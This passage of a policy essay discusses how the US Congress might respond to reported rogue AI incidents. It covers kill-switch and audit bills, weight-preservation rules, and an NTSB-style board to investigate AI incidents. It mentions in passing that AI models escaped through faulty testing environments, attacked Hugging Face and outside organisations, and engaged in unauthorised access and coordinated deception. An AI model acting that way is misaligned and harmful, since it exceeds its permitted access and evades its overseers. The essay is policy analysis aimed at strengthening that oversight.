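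Several bills are before Congress, and none appears to have become law. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that two came out within days of OpenAI's disclosure. One would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. The other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the federal government order a model to be shut down. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

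A shutdown power needs a preservation rule. Otherwise a federal order could make a model as inaccessible to investigators as OpenAI's own lock made the internal research model. A single clause that requires the developer to keep the weights, software and records, and sets a date for deciding on supervised tests, would largely fix this.

Blumenthal and Hawley's broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The department runs laboratories that hold nuclear secrets and some of the world's fastest computers. It is one of the few public bodies that could plausibly run the model and also guard against a weight-theft risk of this size, which makes it a better home for the work than a prosecutor's office. But the bill covers testing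 of advanced systems in general and doesn't create investigators to respond to incidents.

### A board like the one for air crashes

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want Congress to create such investigators. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack. As far as they know, everyone who had examined it by early September had OpenAI's consent. They base their proposal on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates air crashes.

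The NTSB can issue subpoenas, inspect wreckage and interview staff, but it doesn't regulate airlines or fine anybody. It issues a finding of probable cause and makes recommendations that regulators and companies may reject. After a crash, the aircraft's operator has to preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and the relevant records. The operator may move wreckage only to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage to the wreckage. A similar rule would make sense for a dangerous model. The developer could isolate and encrypt the model immediately to protect the public, but would have to keep it intact for the investigators and couldn't decide alone that nobody would ever run it.

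The board does much of its work through what it calls the party system. It invites organisations with relevant knowledge, usually including the manufacturer and the airline, to lend technical staff to the investigation. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties help gather facts and can submit their own conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause. A party that breaks the rules can lose its privileges. In 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation of a door plug that had blown out of a Boeing aircraft, because the company had discussed the investigation with reporters.

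For the Hugging Face attack, the parties might have been OpenAI, Hugging Face, the makers of Artifactory and the creators of ExploitGym. OpenAI would still have supplied most of the knowledge, as it did in August. But it would not have chosen which dates investigators could examine, and they would not have had to worry about being invited back.

The law also keeps the board's investigations separate from lawsuits. A plaintiff can't use its report as evidence in a claim for damages, although much of the factual material behind the report is available. The rule is meant to let engineers speak more freely than they would to a prosecutor. California's suit discourages that openness, because anything an OpenAI employee now writes about June 27 could end up in court. Hawley would presumably answer that companies take care only when they expect to pay. In aviation, the board explains the crash and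 the courts decide who pays for it, and there is no obvious reason why AI incidents couldn't be handled the same way.

Arnold and Llerena anticipate some of the objections. They would open investigations only when clear triggers are met and limit them to the incident, protect certain confidential information by law, and give one agency priority so that a developer doesn't face duplicate inquiries. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) instead emphasizes systemic failures, arguing that the government must evaluate them with a view to regulation.

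A narrow inquiry is faster and easier for a developer to accept. But models from several companies got onto the internet through faulty environments at the same testing firm, and an investigator confined to one company's incident could miss the connection. The NTSB addresses this problem by publishing separate studies of safety issues common to many accidents, and an AI board could do the same.

Deciding what should trigger an investigation by a new AI agency would take more thought than it does for the NTSB. An airliner crash is obvious, whereas Anthropic's attacks on outside organisations went unnoticed for months. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* proposes mandatory reporting and independent review for failures such as unauthorised access, escape from an assigned task and coordinated deception. The Hugging Face attack would have met these criteria. Most of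 OpenAI's 80 cases might also meet them, which is more than a new agency could examine in depth.

The cost can be roughly estimated from METR's work. Sending three investigators for six days, with $400,000 worth of computing, to each of 80 cases would take

80 × 3 × 6 = 1,440 working days, or about six and a half years of one person's time

80 × $400,000 = $32 million in computing

This leaves out the writing and the questions that METR had to omit. Even so, a few dozen staff could review every case briefly and investigate the worst ones properly, and this would cost little compared with what the industry spends. Computing would cost less per case if the board already had good tools for searching transcripts.

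Finding staff would be harder than paying for computers. The people best able to read a training record mostly work for AI developers, at salaries no agency can match, and many of the others work for the few nonprofits that already evaluate those developers. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting the board bring in outside experts such as METR. This would work reasonably well if the board, not the developer, chose and paid them. The board would also need enough permanent staff to judge the experts' work, especially when AI agents do most of the reading.

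Developers object most to losing secrecy, and aviation offers a partial answer. The NTSB doesn't release cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could similarly keep weights and training methods confidential and publish the prompts, the agents' reasoning and the decisions of staff. The security risk is more serious than the commercial risk, because a board that stored dangerous models from every developer would be an attractive target for spies. It could avoid this by leaving the weights with the developer and using its legal powers to require supervised tests there.

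The United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board under an executive order in 2022 to investigate major hacking incidents. Its report on a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service harshly criticized the company's security. But the board had no power to issue subpoenas, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A similar board for AI incidents could end the same way if it depended on an executive order, so Congress would have to set its powers, budget and members' terms by statute.
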